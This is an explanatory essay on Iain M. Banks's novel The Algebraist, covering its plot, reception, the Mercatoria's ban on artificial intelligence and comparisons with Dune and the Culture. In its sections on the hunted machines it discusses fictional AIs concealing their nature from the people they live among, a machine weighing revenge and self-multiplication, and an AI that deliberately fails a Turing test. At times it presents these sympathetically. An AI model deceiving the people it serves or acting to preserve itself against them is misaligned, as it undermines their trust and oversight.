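# Iain M. Banks's The Algebraist and its civilization that persecutes artificial intelligences

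## What is The Algebraist about?

*The Algebraist* is a science fiction novel by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks (1954–2013), which Orbit published in October 2004. Its hero is a scholar in a remote star system. The Mercatoria, a hierarchical empire of many species that rules most of the galaxy, drafts him to find the key to a secret network of wormholes while two war fleets race toward his home. The empire has outlawed artificial intelligence since the Machine War, about seven thousand years before the story.

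The official *Biography* on Banks's website says he took several jobs, including hospital porter and oil platform technician, because they left him time to write. His first novel, *The Wasp Factory* (1984), made him well known, partly because it disgusted some reviewers. From 1987 he alternated between general fiction as Iain Banks and science fiction as Iain M. Banks. He added the M, for his middle name, Menzies, so readers could tell which kind of book they were buying. Banks joked that he was trying to win the title of "World's Most Penetrable Pseudonym". According to SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M*, the division has no merit except as marketing.

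Most of Iain M. Banks's novels belong to his series about the Culture, a society without scarcity that people and machines share. *The Algebraist* was his third science fiction novel outside the series, after *Against a Dark Background* (1993) and *Feersum Endjinn* (1994). In an interview for the magazine *The List*, Banks said he wanted to write something really different and avoid getting typecast (Johnstone, 2004).

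### A galaxy joined by wormholes

*The Algebraist* is set in 4034, when humans are newcomers to a civilization billions of years older than they are, yet already live all over it. Barnes & Noble's *With The Algebraist, Iain M. Banks Perfected His Space Opera* explains that advanced species sometimes take embryos from a planet whose people have not yet reached the stars and settle the offspring elsewhere. By the time that planet's people reach the stars, they are a minority of their own species.

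In the galaxy of *The Algebraist*, nothing crosses ordinary space faster than light, so the only quick route is through a wormhole, or arteria. Its two ends, called portals, start in the same place. A ship then carries one to its destination, slower than light, while the other usually stays behind. Linking two systems 200 light years apart therefore takes more than 200 years. Once both portals are in position, the crossing is almost instantaneous. If anyone destroys a portal, the link is lost, and reconnecting the system requires another ship to make the whole journey again.

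Portals are also fragile in a way that the plot's central puzzle depends on. Logos Con Carne's *Banks* (2025) explains that a portal needs flat space and blows up in a gravity gradient. Engineers therefore favour Lagrange points, places near a planet or moon where the gravitational pulls and the motion of the orbit balance. A large enough ship can wreck a portal by coming too close.

The Ulubis system, where the story takes place, lies on the outermost edge of the galaxy. It has had only one portal at a time and has lost several. The first connected it more than three billion years ago, a later one lasted seventy million years, and a third, which the Mercatoria installed, worked for six thousand. Over 250 years before the story opens, the Beyonders attacked and the portal blew up. The Beyonders are groups who live outside the Mercatoria and fight it, and the Mercatoria calls them terrorists.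 The nearest working portal is now 214 years away. A replacement is on its way by ship and should arrive in about seventeen years.

These rules also shape the novel's politics. Banks describes wormholes as choke points in *THE ALGEBRAIST was published in 2004*, his website's page about the novel. Whoever holds the portals controls who and what moves between the stars, which makes a "big proper space empire" possible. The width of the wormholes even determines the proportions of the Mercatoria's warships, which must pass through them.

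### Who wants what

The Mercatoria wants to keep and extend that control. Its subjects are fairly prosperous, according to the blogger at SelfAwarePatterns, but it brutally represses dissent and attacks people beyond its borders. The Beyonders raid its military bases in response. They want to keep the secret wormhole network from the Mercatoria and would like to have it themselves.

They have also made a loose alliance with a much worse ruler, the Archimandrite Luseferous, a warrior priest who leads the Starveling Cult and governs 117 stellar systems. He chose his name because it sounds like that of a half-forgotten Earth deity, and he has had his teeth replaced with diamonds. Banks introduces him in his study, where he keeps the living head of a defeated rebel to use as a punchball. He wants conquest, and his advisers have persuaded him that something at Ulubis is worth a voyage of decades,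 although he admits he is not sure they are right. Banks gave Luseferous a manipulative and horrible father as an excuse of sorts but did not let him improve during the book, saying that a novel with a baddie should have "a proper baddie".

The Dwellers live in the cloud layers of gas-giant planets, including Nasqueron, the largest planet of the Ulubis system, and want very little from anyone. They have existed for most of the life of the galaxy, and one Dweller can live for millions of years or longer. They belong to the Slow, species that live at a far more leisurely pace than the Quick, such as humans. A Dweller may take all day to answer a question. Because they have no need to hurry, they spread from star to star at less than the speed of light, and they now occupy nearly every gas giant in the galaxy.

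The Dwellers have no formal government and stand outside the Mercatoria's authority. They compete for kudos, the good opinion of other Dwellers. They join clubs enthusiastically, hunt their own young, and stage Formal Wars over trifles as a spectator sport. Their libraries hold material left by millions of dead civilizations, mostly unsorted and much of it nonsense, though some is real history. Many Dwellers know nothing about their own people's weapons, and outsiders suspect that the rumours of Dweller military power are only boasting.

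Galactic history suggests otherwise. *The Algebraist, Iain M. Banks* quotes a long passage about what tends to happen to species that start a fight with the Dwellers. Perhaps ages later, a small planet appears in the offender's home system, along with moons, asteroids and rubble, all travelling at nearly the speed of light. The light that would reveal the attack arrives only just ahead of it, leaving almost no time to react.

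### The search for the Transform

Fassin Taak is a Slow Seer, a scholar who studies the Dwellers, often by slowing his own metabolism to talk with them. His family lives on a moon of Nasqueron and has followed the profession for generations. The expedition, or "delve", that made Taak's reputation lasted six years for his body and nearly a century for everyone else. His uncle has headed the family for almost three centuries of body time, or more than fourteen centuries of calendar time.

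On a delve long before the story begins, Taak obtained a book and published it for other scholars without seeing its importance. Readers elsewhere in the galaxy noticed that it was relevant to the Dweller List, a legendary set of coordinates for a wormhole network that the Dwellers had built for themselves. Many people doubted that the network existed, since Dwellers readily make journeys of a hundred thousand years and have little need for shortcuts. But the Mercatoria has spent thousands of years laying its own portals one by one, and the List might give it access to a finished network reaching most inhabited systems. The Beyonders destroyed the Ulubis portal to stop the Mercatoria from learning the secret.

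The List alone is useless for finding the portals. It shows where the Dwellers live, but a portal is a small object that could be anywhere in a star system where gravity is flat enough. A searcher also needs the Transform, a piece of alien algebra that should convert the listed positions into exact ones. The book takes its title from this algebra.

Taak learns all this from an emissarial projection, a transmitted set of questions and answers that can hold a conversation, which the authorities beam to his family's house. They draft him into a military-religious order he has barely heard of and send him back to Nasqueron to find the Transform before Luseferous arrives. He resists until they make clear that his family and friends will suffer if he refuses. They do not know that Taak has for some time been a secret agent of the Beyonders, and he alerts the Beyonders to the mission. He turned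 against the Mercatoria partly because of its treatment of thinking machines.

Taak spends much of what follows chasing one evasive Dweller after another. He travels in a person-sized craft that packs him in gel to protect him from the crushing gravity. Colonel Hatherence, a superior officer who tends to ignore his advice, and a Dweller named Y'sul go with him. They accidentally set off a nuclear mine. The trail eventually leads out of Ulubis through the secret wormhole network, confirming that it exists. The Dwellers also turn out to be hiding some of the outlawed machines.

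The invaders meanwhile reach Ulubis and easily overwhelm its defences, but then discover that the Mercatoria's relief fleet is stronger and much closer than they expected. The Beyonders give up hope of finding Taak in time and withdraw. Luseferous stays, demands that the Dwellers hand Taak over, and begins firing living captives into space toward the planet, promising to continue until they comply. A watching Dweller replies, "I do hope you have enough people." When Luseferous threatens the Dwellers with antimatter weapons, they shatter his fleet, and he flees with the Mercatoria in pursuit.

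Taak comes home with part of his memory erased and has to work out the answer from the remaining clues. The Transform looks at first like a null result, according to Logos Con Carne, because a correction of zero leaves the list of gas giants unchanged. But the Dwellers have put their portals in the cores of the gas giants they live on. A portal can rest safely at the exact centre of a planet because the pull of the surrounding mass cancels out there, and the planet's bulk also hides it. Nobody ever needed the Transform, and an attentive reader could have solved the puzzle early, since Banks provides the clues from the start.

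Knowing where the portals are is not enough to use them, and Banks leaves open whether the Dwellers will let other species use them. Taak leaves Ulubis and joins the Beyonders after learning that an old friend, the family's gardener, is an artificial intelligence. Banks said in 2004 that the story could become a trilogy, but he never wrote a sequel.

### What readers made of it

The novel was one of five finalists for the 2005 Hugo Award for Best Novel, a leading science fiction prize. The Hugo Awards' *2005 Hugo Awards* lists Susanna Clarke's *Jonathan Strange & Mr. Norrell* as the winner. Banks never had another novel shortlisted for the award. The American edition followed in September 2005, and Publishers Weekly, in *The Algebraist*, called it a "gloriously over-the-top" space opera. Opinion in Britain had been more divided. When the finalists were announced, Farrell (2005) wrote in *Hugo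 nominees* that he loved Banks's work and had read the other four finalists, but that this book's reviews were too mixed for him to buy it in hardback.

Several reviewers complained about the book's length and structure. The early chapters raise the question of what a just society would be. In them, a capable and fairly decent man works for an empire he despises, then is sent to live among people who get along without any government. The story then becomes a comic quest, and the question is mostly dropped. Clegg (2017) complained that the treasure hunt "just goes on and on and on" and estimated that it takes up probably half the book.

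Taak hurries to find the Transform so that help can reach Ulubis in time, but as a disappointed reviewer points out in Kara.Reviews' *The Algebraist*, his success or failure makes no difference to the invasion. The reviewer also asks why proof of the network would make the Dwellers share it, given that they answer force with overwhelming force. The question is fair, and Banks more or less concedes the point with his open ending. The quest also displaces the question about justice, and it changes too little to be a good replacement.

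The Dwellers are the funniest thing in the novel and its one example of a society that has lasted. Empires have risen and collapsed around them for billions of years while they organized clubs and war regattas. The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns was struck that they have no formal government yet seem to function as if they had one. They also hunt their own children, and Banks does not present them as a model. He shows that such a society could endure, but he never explains in any detail how it holds together and says little about whether it is just.

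Many readers were content with the invention for its own sake. Even the unhappy reviewer at Kara.Reviews credited the Dwellers with nearly everything good in the book and wanted more of them. Silver, in *THE ALGEBRAIST*, thought Banks could have written a tighter, shorter book, but found that the long conversations made the galaxy rich and mysterious. The reviewer in *The Algebraist, Iain M. Banks* would have cut fifty or a hundred pages but still judged the novel close to the best the genre could do, largely because Banks mentions in passing ideas that he could have spent far longer on.

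## How does the Mercatoria outlaw artificial intelligence, and why?

The Mercatoria justifies its ban on artificial intelligence with its own account of history, in which the machines were to blame for the Machine War and the empire that rose afterwards gave the galaxy a lasting peace.

### The official history

Banks tells this history in a few lines about the wormholes of Ulubis. A disaster called the Arteria Collapse cut off ninety-five per cent of the connected galaxy. The galaxy then lost more of its portals in the War of the New Quick and the Machine War. The Mercatoria came after these wars. It began the galaxy's fourth wormhole network and brought lasting peace, "at least by the estimation of those who controlled it".

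The wormhole that connected Ulubis to the third network lasted seventy million peaceful years, roughly ten thousand times as long as the Mercatoria has existed. Most of the lost connections date from the Arteria Collapse, before the Machine War, and nothing in the passage links machines to that collapse. Peace under the Mercatoria is also patchy. Luseferous, now a warlord, once represented his region at the Supreme Galactic Assembly. *Neat lifeforms, but chokes on its own atmosphere* (couchtomoon, 2015) quotes a line about "background micro-violence" so constant that people have started calling it the Hum.

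The Mercatoria's claim about who caused the war is harder to check. In the opening chapter, a hunted machine thinks of what its enemies have done as "generacide" and believes that its kind is owed vengeance. But the machine has good reason to hate the Mercatoria, and its complaint is about the killing, which could be just as wrong even if machines had attacked first. The opening pages confirm that there was a war, that the galaxy lost portals because of it, and that somebody is still killing machines, but they don't establish who started the war.

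Reviewers describe the Machine War differently. *EPS Review #93* (2004) describes "a war to wipe out AIs", which makes the machines the targets from the start. SelfAwarePatterns mentions only a machine war that ended with most of the empire's artificial intelligences destroyed. Dusk Before the Dawn's *bookrev* (2007) calls the aim of destroying the rest "genocidal" and traces that aim to the war. The name is also ambiguous, since a "Machine War" could be one that machines waged or one that others waged on them.

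The Dwellers might know better, because they live so long that many who were alive during the war, seven thousand years ago, should still be living. Their libraries also hold records written outside the Mercatoria. When the story opens, Taak has just returned from a delve with a jumble of poetry, myth and history. The only parts he can readily identify concern mostly local events during the Machine War, and he plans to study them first. On an earlier delve he sat in on a symposium that compared the way Dwellers hunt with the methods of the Machine War Inquisitories, using examples from the Ulubis system, some of them from Taak's own moon. The Inquisitories therefore hunted even in this remote system, and a Slow Seer can learn about it from people the Mercatoria does not control.

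### What the law still allows

The law allows nothing closer to an artificial intelligence than an emissarial projection, as Slovius explains when he warns his nephew Taak that one is on its way to the house. The senders transmit "a tuned suite of queries and responses" by laser to a distant place, where it acts as an envoy. Slovius compares it to a library. It consists of statements, questions and answers that branch in many directions, with rules for the order in which they come out. In equipment with enough capacity, it can carry on what seems very like an intelligent conversation.

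The authorities need such a device because Ulubis has no working portal. They send the projection from the ship that is bringing a new portal. Taak would wait years for a reply if he beamed a question back to the ship, so the projection is made to answer him itself.

The projection is legal because it contains only prepared lines and rules for choosing among them. Within that limit, engineers can make it behave as much like a person as they can manage. Slovius does not sound wholly convinced. He begins his explanation with "If we are to believe what we are told" and hesitates before calling the projection an entity.

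His doubt is reasonable, because the distinction gets harder to maintain as the conversation gets better. Suppose a listener could say any of a thousand things at each turn, and the builders want a reply that fits everything said so far. They need a thousand replies for the first turn, a million for the second, and a 1 followed by thirty zeros for the tenth. Nobody can write that many lines, so a projection that can handle a long, unpredictable conversation needs rules that treat similar questions alike, keep track of what matters and put replies together from parts.

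Each of those rules does a little of what understanding does in a person. With enough of them, it becomes unclear why the result should count as a library and not a mind. Slovius's definition doesn't specify when the rules become too clever. The Mercatoria could set a limit, for example on how far a projection may adapt its answers, but the limit would be a matter of degree, and engineers would have good reason to build right up to it.

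Judging a machine by its construction still has some merit. A law based on behaviour would ban the projection, because it talks well, and allow any artificial intelligence that pretended to be unintelligent. Taak is friends with his family's gardener for years before he learns that the gardener is an artificial intelligence. Conversation would never have revealed this, but an inspector who knew what to look for might have discovered it by examining the gardener's insides.

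Inspection only works where inspectors can get in, and it gives a lot of power to whoever decides what they have found. Slovius says a projection would probably come from the Engineers, the Administrata or perhaps the Omnocracy, all official bodies. He calls projections extremely rare, and neither he nor Taak seems ever to have dealt with one. Officials can therefore use the nearest thing to an artificial intelligence, and the man who receives it has to take their word that it is nothing more.

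### Hunters and rulers

The hunt in the opening chapter shows how the ban is enforced. At least three needle ships search the cloud of icy debris at the edge of a star system. They follow a grid, sweeping lasers over one dark lump after another, and are prepared to go on for "a moment, a month or a millennium". The machine they are hunting knows that hunters have taken other machines apart before killing them. Banks stresses how dull the work is, describing the search as militarily precise and bureaucratically plodding. The Machine War ended long ago, and these crews are carrying out a policy. It takes a lot of effort, since a single machine can hide in a volume of space that warships need years to search.

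The Mercatoria rules by force and rank. h2g2's *The Non-Culture Science Fiction of Iain M Banks* describes it as a military dictatorship under a species that resembles manta rays, in which humans have few rights. Logos Con Carne calls its rule mostly benevolent, though also "iron". The same review quotes a long, foul-mouthed rant about a decision over who owns a space habitat, in which the speaker had no say. The speaker cannot work out which level of government to blame and goes down the ranks from the Hierchon to the Peregal, the Apparitor and finally the Diegesian, the local governor or mayor.

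Taak gets the same treatment when officials draft him and threaten the people he loves. The ban on thinking machines needs no special explanation, because if a government like this fears them, it will use the tools it already uses on everyone else. The ban is also convenient for the authorities. They can justify searching anywhere because a machine might be hiding in any lump of ice, and they can keep searching indefinitely because nobody can prove that the last machine is dead.

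This is an interpretation, and Banks could have meant the fear to be sincere. Rulers can also believe in a danger while profiting from it. The novel's date gives the political reading some support. couchtomoon calls the novel a clear example of science fiction influenced by the attacks of 11 September 2001, citing the Hum, the wormhole portals as natural targets for terrorists, and the authorities who admit only much later that "Mistakes Were Made". couchtomoon does not discuss the machines, but their persecution fits the pattern well, with an old catastrophe, a hidden enemy, and emergency powers that outlast the emergency. Another reviewer, at majid.info, wonders how far the "rapacious Mercatoria" is an allegory, given Banks's left-wing politics and dislike of Thatcherism.

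The reviewer at Kara.Reviews accepts that the ban matters to how the Mercatoria is built but cannot see why the book also needs a subplot about hidden machines. One answer is that Taak's disgust at the persecution helps explain why he would spy for the empire's enemies even though he is comfortable, respected and in line for a senior post.

### The Truth

Followers of the Truth, the Mercatoria's religion, believe that what looks like real life is a simulation running on an enormous computer in some larger reality. They treat this as close to proven. Banks writes of "piously invoked statistical certitudes", and the adverb suggests that he is less sure.

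The statistics presumably depend on how many people live inside simulations compared with outside them. If one real civilization runs 999 simulations of history, each containing as many people as the civilization itself, only one person in a thousand lives outside a simulation. Someone who cannot tell whether they are simulated should therefore put the chance at 99.9 per cent. More simulations would bring that figure closer to certainty.

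*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave a careful version of this argument the year before the novel was published. It concludes only that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run such simulations, civilizations that can run them will hardly ever do so, or we are almost certainly living in one. The Truth simply asserts the last of these.

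Believers in Banks's galaxy have some reason to ignore the possibility of early extinction, since advanced species are everywhere and the Dwellers have lasted for billions of years. But they should take more seriously the possibility that advanced civilizations choose not to run simulations. A simulation full of people who think and feel would be full of artificial minds, and the Mercatoria bans all of them. Its law illustrates why a powerful civilization might never run such a simulation. A believer could rightly reply that the rules of this galaxy reveal nothing about the larger reality outside, but that also undermines their statistical argument, because this galaxy is their only evidence of what advanced civilizations do.

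Nexon (2012), in *Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata*, quotes the faith's doctrine that once enough intelligent beings accept the truth, the simulation will lose its value to whoever set it up, and "the whole thing would collapse". Another version holds that life is a test of whether its subjects can work out what they are. There may be a reward either way. The Truth can absorb every other religion by explaining it as something that developed inside the simulation. For people who dislike religion, it can be presented as a philosophy or a scientific hypothesis.

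A faith that needs enormous numbers of converts from every species suits an empire that wants to govern all of them. It can also be used to excuse cruelty. Luseferous grew up in the Truth, and in a passage that couchtomoon quotes, he considers whether behind it may lie the idea that nothing anyone does really matters, because life might be only a game. That idea would comfort a torturer like him, but it doesn't follow from the doctrine, because simulated people can still suffer.

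If the Truth is correct, every believer is a mind running on a computer, just as an artificial intelligence is. The needle ships' crews would be simulated beings who kill other beings for having artificial minds. The passages that Nexon and couchtomoon quote do not mention the ban, so this contradiction is an inference from the doctrine. A believer could argue that the simulation's makers intended living creatures, but not machines, to have minds. But the faith holds that the machines and the people who built them are part of the simulation too.

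### The comparison with Dune

The best-known ban on thinking machines in science fiction is in Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), and a review at majid.info draws the comparison, describing Taak's society as quasi-feudal and complete with "a full-blown Butlerian Jihad". In Herbert's fiction, the Butlerian Jihad was a revolt in which people across many planets destroyed their computers, robots and artificial intelligences, about ten thousand years before the first novel begins. The ban survives as a commandment in the empire's scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

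The Mercatoria blames the machines themselves, but Herbert's reason is different. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* explains that people had come to depend on machines so heavily that a class of technocrats gained control of society. The rebels feared those technocrats more than the machines, which were not trying to exterminate anyone. A character in the first novel says that people handed their thinking to machines in the hope of freedom, which only allowed "other men with machines to enslave them".

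The bans also differ in scope. Herbert's characters avoid nearly every kind of computer. Instead, their society trains people called Mentats to do the work of computers, and its pilots rely on a drug to guide ships between the stars. According to Popular Science, the ban let Herbert skip the question of far-future artificial intelligence and concentrate on power, gender and social structure.

The Mercatoria gives up much less. Its people lack thinking machines, but they still have electronic libraries, elaborate medical implants and ships that travel at close to the speed of light. In Taak's family home, at least, human servants do much of the work that thinking machines might do. One of them holds Slovius upright in his pool and wipes his chin. The chief servant, Verpych, is supposed to lie dormant until the family moves to its winter house, more than eighty days later, and the household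 is shocked when somebody wakes him early. Banks does not say whether the ban explains any of this, and the family may simply like living grandly.

A more important difference for judging the two laws is that the Mercatoria's harms machines that already exist. Herbert's commandment forbids people from building thinking machines, and none are left by the time of *Dune*. In *The Algebraist*, some have survived and want to go on living. The Mercatoria is therefore punishing them for existing, thousands of years after a war in which many of them may have had no part.

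The Mercatoria's ban has not even removed the danger that Herbert's rebels feared, which was a ruling class with machines that everyone else had to trust. Its officials keep the emissarial projection for their own use, and they send one to a scholar's house when they want to order him into military service.

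## What are the hunted machines like?

The machines that the Mercatoria hunts are much more than emissarial projections. One is terrified of dying, and another fusses over a lawn. Banks introduces both in the first few pages without yet revealing that either is a machine.

### The machine in the ice

The first chapter opens with something drifting among frozen debris, trying to blend in while the needle ships search. Banks calls it only "it", and the word "machine" never appears in the scene, so a new reader has to guess what it is from small clues. It floats in the deep cold without a ship, considers escaping into a "closedown sleep", and thinks "Dear Reason" where a frightened person might call on God. Slovius doesn't mention that the law forbids artificial intelligence until later in the chapter.

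By then the reader knows how the machine feels. Each time the lasers go dark, it starts to hope the hunters will give up, though it knows this is irrational. It fears for others as well as itself, because many of its kind assumed they would be safe in places like this one, and this was almost the first place the hunters looked. It works out the pattern of the search but can only watch the beams come closer.

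It also mourns its work. It had hoped that its studies, whose subject Banks doesn't specify, would lead to one great revelation, which it will now never have or pass on. In this it resembles Taak, a scholar whose own studies the Mercatoria is about to interrupt. The machine's only remaining choice is whether to die with some elegance, and the scene ends before the ships reach it.

The machine imagines what it might do if the ships went away. It might stay in orbit for ever, drift off into exile or shut itself down. Or it might "plot and plan and gather", then build, multiply and attack. It recognizes that "this was why they hunted", so it agrees with its hunters about what a survivor could do. It also thinks revenge would be just, "by any algebra of justice under any sun you cared to name".

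Banks could have left out the machine's thoughts of revenge and given readers a purely innocent victim. He does soften them a little, since revenge comes last, after several harmless possibilities, and the machine is only supposing. But the machine is angry. It thinks that its enemies "all" deserve punishment, and it doesn't say whether that means the crews of the needle ships or everyone who lives under the Mercatoria. The phrase also gives the book's title a second meaning besides the alien algebra of the Transform, that of an algebra in which more killing balances the killing already done.

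The machine calls what its enemies did "generacide", Banks's own variation on "genocide". He doesn't explain the word, but he may have built it from "genera", the plural of "genus". It would then mean killing whole kinds of being, a larger crime than killing one people.

### The machines among the Dwellers

Other machines are better protected. The Dwellers shelter some of them from the Mercatoria, and Taak travels with a few of these during his search. They are formidable fighters and kill a group of elite soldiers. The reviewer in *EPS Review #93* loved this scene and the one in which a Dweller defence device destroys the Mercatoria's warships, explaining, "I guess we are all suckers for revenge flicks."

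Many readers probably felt the same. The machine in the ice could only imagine its revenge, but these machines take some, and a reader who cheers has accepted part of the first machine's reasoning. The scene also supports the Mercatoria officials' claim that machines are dangerous, because a few of them defeat professional killers.

The Dwellers seem to have come to no harm by taking the machines in, so the two can evidently live together. But the Dwellers can destroy an invasion fleet, which gives any guest a strong reason not to turn on them. A human town that took in the same machines would have to rely much more on the machines' goodwill.

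### The Head Gardener

The Head Gardener of the Autumn House, where Taak's family lives, narrates the prologue, in which very little happens. The gardener stands in a stream trimming a bush, exchanges a few polite words with Taak, and watches a little girl called Zab run up to fetch him. Taak discovers only at the end of the novel that the gardener is an artificial intelligence.

On rereading, the prologue has plenty of clues to what its narrator is. The narrator gives no name, saying that a proper name would be presumptuous, and the family calls it only by its title, head gardener, or the initials HG. It braces three limbs against the current and keeps clipping, so it must have at least four. Although the water is rushing hard enough to worry Taak, the gardener hears someone "small and light" running up the steps further down the garden. It guesses from the rhythm of the footsteps that this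 is Zab, and notices that she is in more of a hurry than usual.

The gardener is also careful in conversation. When Taak asks about the gardens, it gives a short answer, though it could have told him much more, and waits to find out whether he is "merely indulging in phatic discourse" (small talk).

None of this gives the secret away on a first reading, because the galaxy is full of other species. Extra limbs and sharp hearing suggest an alien, and the formal manner suits an old family servant. In the prologue, Banks also mentions an alien species, the Rehlide, thought to have built the ruined temple above the gardens.

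The gardener also has a personality that doesn't seem designed to fool anyone. It calls the gardens both its duty and its pleasure. It wanders into the history of an unsuccessful lawn, then drops the subject when it realizes that its enthusiasms may be "getting the better of" it. The gardener tells this story to the reader, not to Taak, so it isn't performing for the people it has to deceive. That makes the story different from a digression that a skilled engineer might give an emissarial projection to make it seem more natural.

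The hunted machine that appears immediately after the prologue hid in the emptiest place it could find, where the hunters expected it to go. The machine in the prologue has hidden more successfully by taking a job with a respectable family, in a crowded house where it greets people every day.

At the very end of the novel, Taak tells the gardener, a machine, that one day they will all be free. He treats the machine's freedom and his own as a single cause. The Mercatoria has never hunted him for what he is, but it did draft him against his will. It still rules when he says this, so their freedom is only a hope.

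The line made one reader suspect that Taak might be a machine too. In an exchange printed below the EPS review, the reader also points to the incomplete erasure of Taak's memory, the time he spends sealed in his small craft, and an uncle who is "pro-AI". The reviewer reasonably replies that Taak would hardly have kept pretending to be human while travelling with other machines, and the evidence that he is human is much stronger. But once the gardener's secret comes out, a reader can start to suspect every other character of being a machine, which is roughly how the Mercatoria wants its subjects to see one another.

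### Why Banks hides what they are

Banks had used a similar trick before. A column in the American magazine *Fantasy & Science Fiction* describes his short story "The Road of Skulls", in which the reader begins to wonder who is telling the tale so charmingly. The narrator turns out to be the "horse" pulling the wagon, an intelligent alien working under cover. A reader on The StoryGraph noticed that Banks had reused ideas from his Culture novels in *The Algebraist*, including the final revelation.

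This trick bears on the ban because it keeps readers from judging the narrator by what they already thought about machines. In the prologue they meet a modest, slightly pedantic gardener whom a child waves goodbye to. When they learn hundreds of pages later that the gardener is a machine, they have to decide whether this changes their opinion of someone they already know. Taak faces the same decision after a friendship of many years.

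In *What Borne Knows About Caring For The Unclassifiable*, Suzzi finds this order of events important in Jeff VanderMeer's novel *Borne*, where a scavenger named Rachel takes home a small, strange creature and decides to keep it before she knows what it is. Rachel is aware that she doesn't know what the creature is, whereas Taak and the reader wrongly think they know what the gardener is.

The gardener is also the only machine in the book with an ordinary life to lose, which is another answer to the reviewer at Kara.Reviews who questioned the hidden machines. Without the gardener, readers would see machines mainly as victims or fighters, and would have to accept without seeing it that one could live peacefully among people.

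### Does the hunt create the danger?

The machine in the ice wants revenge for what the hunters and their predecessors did to its kind. It would have no such motive if they had left the machines alone, so to this extent the hunt causes the hatred that the hunters fear.

The ban also gives peaceful machines a reason to arm themselves. A machine that already faces death for existing risks little further punishment by attacking. Suppose the hunters eventually catch nine out of ten machines that live quietly, but only eight out of ten that build weapons and find allies. A machine that wants only to survive should then build weapons and find allies, even if it has no grudge against anyone. If the law spared quiet machines, the same machine would be safer living quietly.

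Thousands of years of hunting would also change which machines survived. Trusting machines that announced themselves would die early, leaving mostly those that were good at hiding, lying or fighting. A reviewer on Goodreads repeats the worry that the scariest artificial intelligence would be one that could deliberately fail the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The gardener does something similar when it lets people take it for a harmless living servant. An inspector would see it as an infiltrator that had fooled a family for years, but under this law it could not have told them the truth without risking its life.

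Banks shows a smaller version of the cycle in the next scene, which introduces the warlord Luseferous. He is torturing a man who tried to assassinate him, and explains that he has only ever wanted "to make everybody safer". He blames people who hate him, and never considers that they might hate him for his conquests and cruelty. He then admits that the invasion he is about to launch "might not make us all safer at all", but he is going ahead with it anyway. Luseferous is not hunting machines here, but Banks has moved straight from a creature that cannot find safety to a tyrant who uses safety as his excuse, and the word recurs so often that the pairing looks deliberate.

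However, persecution explains the machines' motives better than their power, since a well-treated machine could also build and multiply. Banks doesn't say how fast, but if one machine could copy itself every year, and each copy did the same, there would be more than a billion after thirty years. Anyone who understood this would see why even one survivor matters, and would have worried about machines before any of them had a grievance.

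Whether the danger or the persecution came first depends on who started the Machine War. If the machines did, the hunt has prolonged an existing danger, but if their enemies did, persecution may have created it. Another reviewer on Goodreads accepts the official account, writing that artificial intelligence "nearly killed everyone", but still considers the ban a mistake because it condemns a civilization to stagnate while its rivals use thinking machines. The reviewer expects a civilization to fall behind even under the milder policies of stopping machines from becoming conscious or locking them up without bodies or networks.

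The remaining case against the hunt is more modest. The hunt keeps giving the surviving machines new reasons to be dangerous, even if it may not have created the danger, and after seven thousand years it still hasn't eliminated them.

### Caution and collective punishment

Banks invented these machines and could make them as likeable as he wanted, as he often did with his machines. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, found that humans and artificial intelligences in three of his other novels shared highly developed emotions, among other things. The machine in the ice, with its hope and terror, fits this pattern. A real thinking machine might have no such feelings, or might display them without having them.

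The gardener's charm proves even less. Banks could have kept the prologue word for word and ended the novel with the gardener murdering the family. Readers who returned to the prologue would then have found the gardener's sharp hearing and careful answers sinister. Because the prologue would suit either ending, it doesn't show whether a machine like this would be safe.

But the novel can make a case against the Mercatoria without showing that machines are safe, because it objects to collective punishment, which means punishing every member of a group for what some of them did. The needle ships hunt the machine in the ice regardless of what it has done. Instead of killing every machine, a cautious government could forbid anyone to build new ones, watch those that remained and keep them away from weapons.

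This is also the best reason to read the machines as a persecuted minority. The StoryGraph reader saw them as struggling to be recognized as sentient, and the Goodreads reviewer who brought up the Turing test asked whether restricting conscious machines might be like institutional racism. The comparison works well for guilt, because a machine is no more responsible for its kind's past than a person is. It is weaker when applied to risk, because racists invent or exaggerate differences between people, while a mind that could copy itself a billion times really would be different from a human being, and a fair law might have to take that into account.

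The Mercatoria could reply that it is quarantining the machines, not punishing them. Governments sometimes quarantine healthy people who may be carrying a deadly disease, without blaming them, and a machine that could start another war might deserve similar treatment even if it was innocent. But doctors try to find out who is infected, and they release people once the danger has passed. The machine in the ice knows what the hunters do to the machines they catch, and it considers exile, sleep and revenge but never giving itself up.

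## How does the book compare with the Culture novels?

In the Culture novels, thinking machines are citizens with votes and have no need to hide. A clever enough machine may run a whole artificial world. In *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), Banks explains how he imagined such a society working, and many of the arrangements he describes have a harsh counterpart in the Mercatoria.

### How the Culture works

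The Culture began about nine thousand years ago, when space-dwellers from seven or eight humanoid species broke away from the states and companies that had controlled them. They allied their ships and habitats to stay independent. The Culture now has about thirty trillion people, and most live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that circle a star and spin to produce gravity. A single Orbital may eventually hold fifty billion people.

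Drones are floating robots, usually a little cleverer than a human being. Banks told Conyers to "think sarcastic suitcases" and said that drones and humans have equal rights (*In conversation with David Conyers*, 2011). Minds are vastly more intelligent. Every starship is controlled by one, so it needs no crew. Banks thought a human captain giving orders to such a ship would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about. The machine that controls an Orbital is often a Mind too. It sits at the Hub, in the middle of the ring, and runs or helps to run the transport, factories, maintenance, communications and library.

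In the Culture, no conscious machine has to do drudgery, because Banks assumes that a machine well below the level of consciousness can do any job. Even a factory computer that would astonish us is only a "glorified calculator" to a Mind. Banks writes that using it is no more exploitation than eating fruit from a tree that an insect pollinated.

The Culture therefore has to distinguish thinking machines from mere devices, just as the Mercatoria does when it permits the emissarial projection. Banks doesn't say how the Culture's designers tell the two apart, and they could presumably get it wrong. If they mistook a conscious being for a device, they would be putting it to work in a factory without knowing it was conscious. The Mercatoria's inspectors could make the opposite mistake and destroy a device that had never been able to think.

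### Power, property and dissent

The Culture has no laws and nothing much like a government. Anyone may propose a vote on any issue at any time, and each citizen has one vote. When an issue concerns only part of a habitat, everyone it affects can take part, human or machine. A Hub or another supervising machine then usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. One of the Culture's few strict rules is that the more a person wants power, the less they should get.

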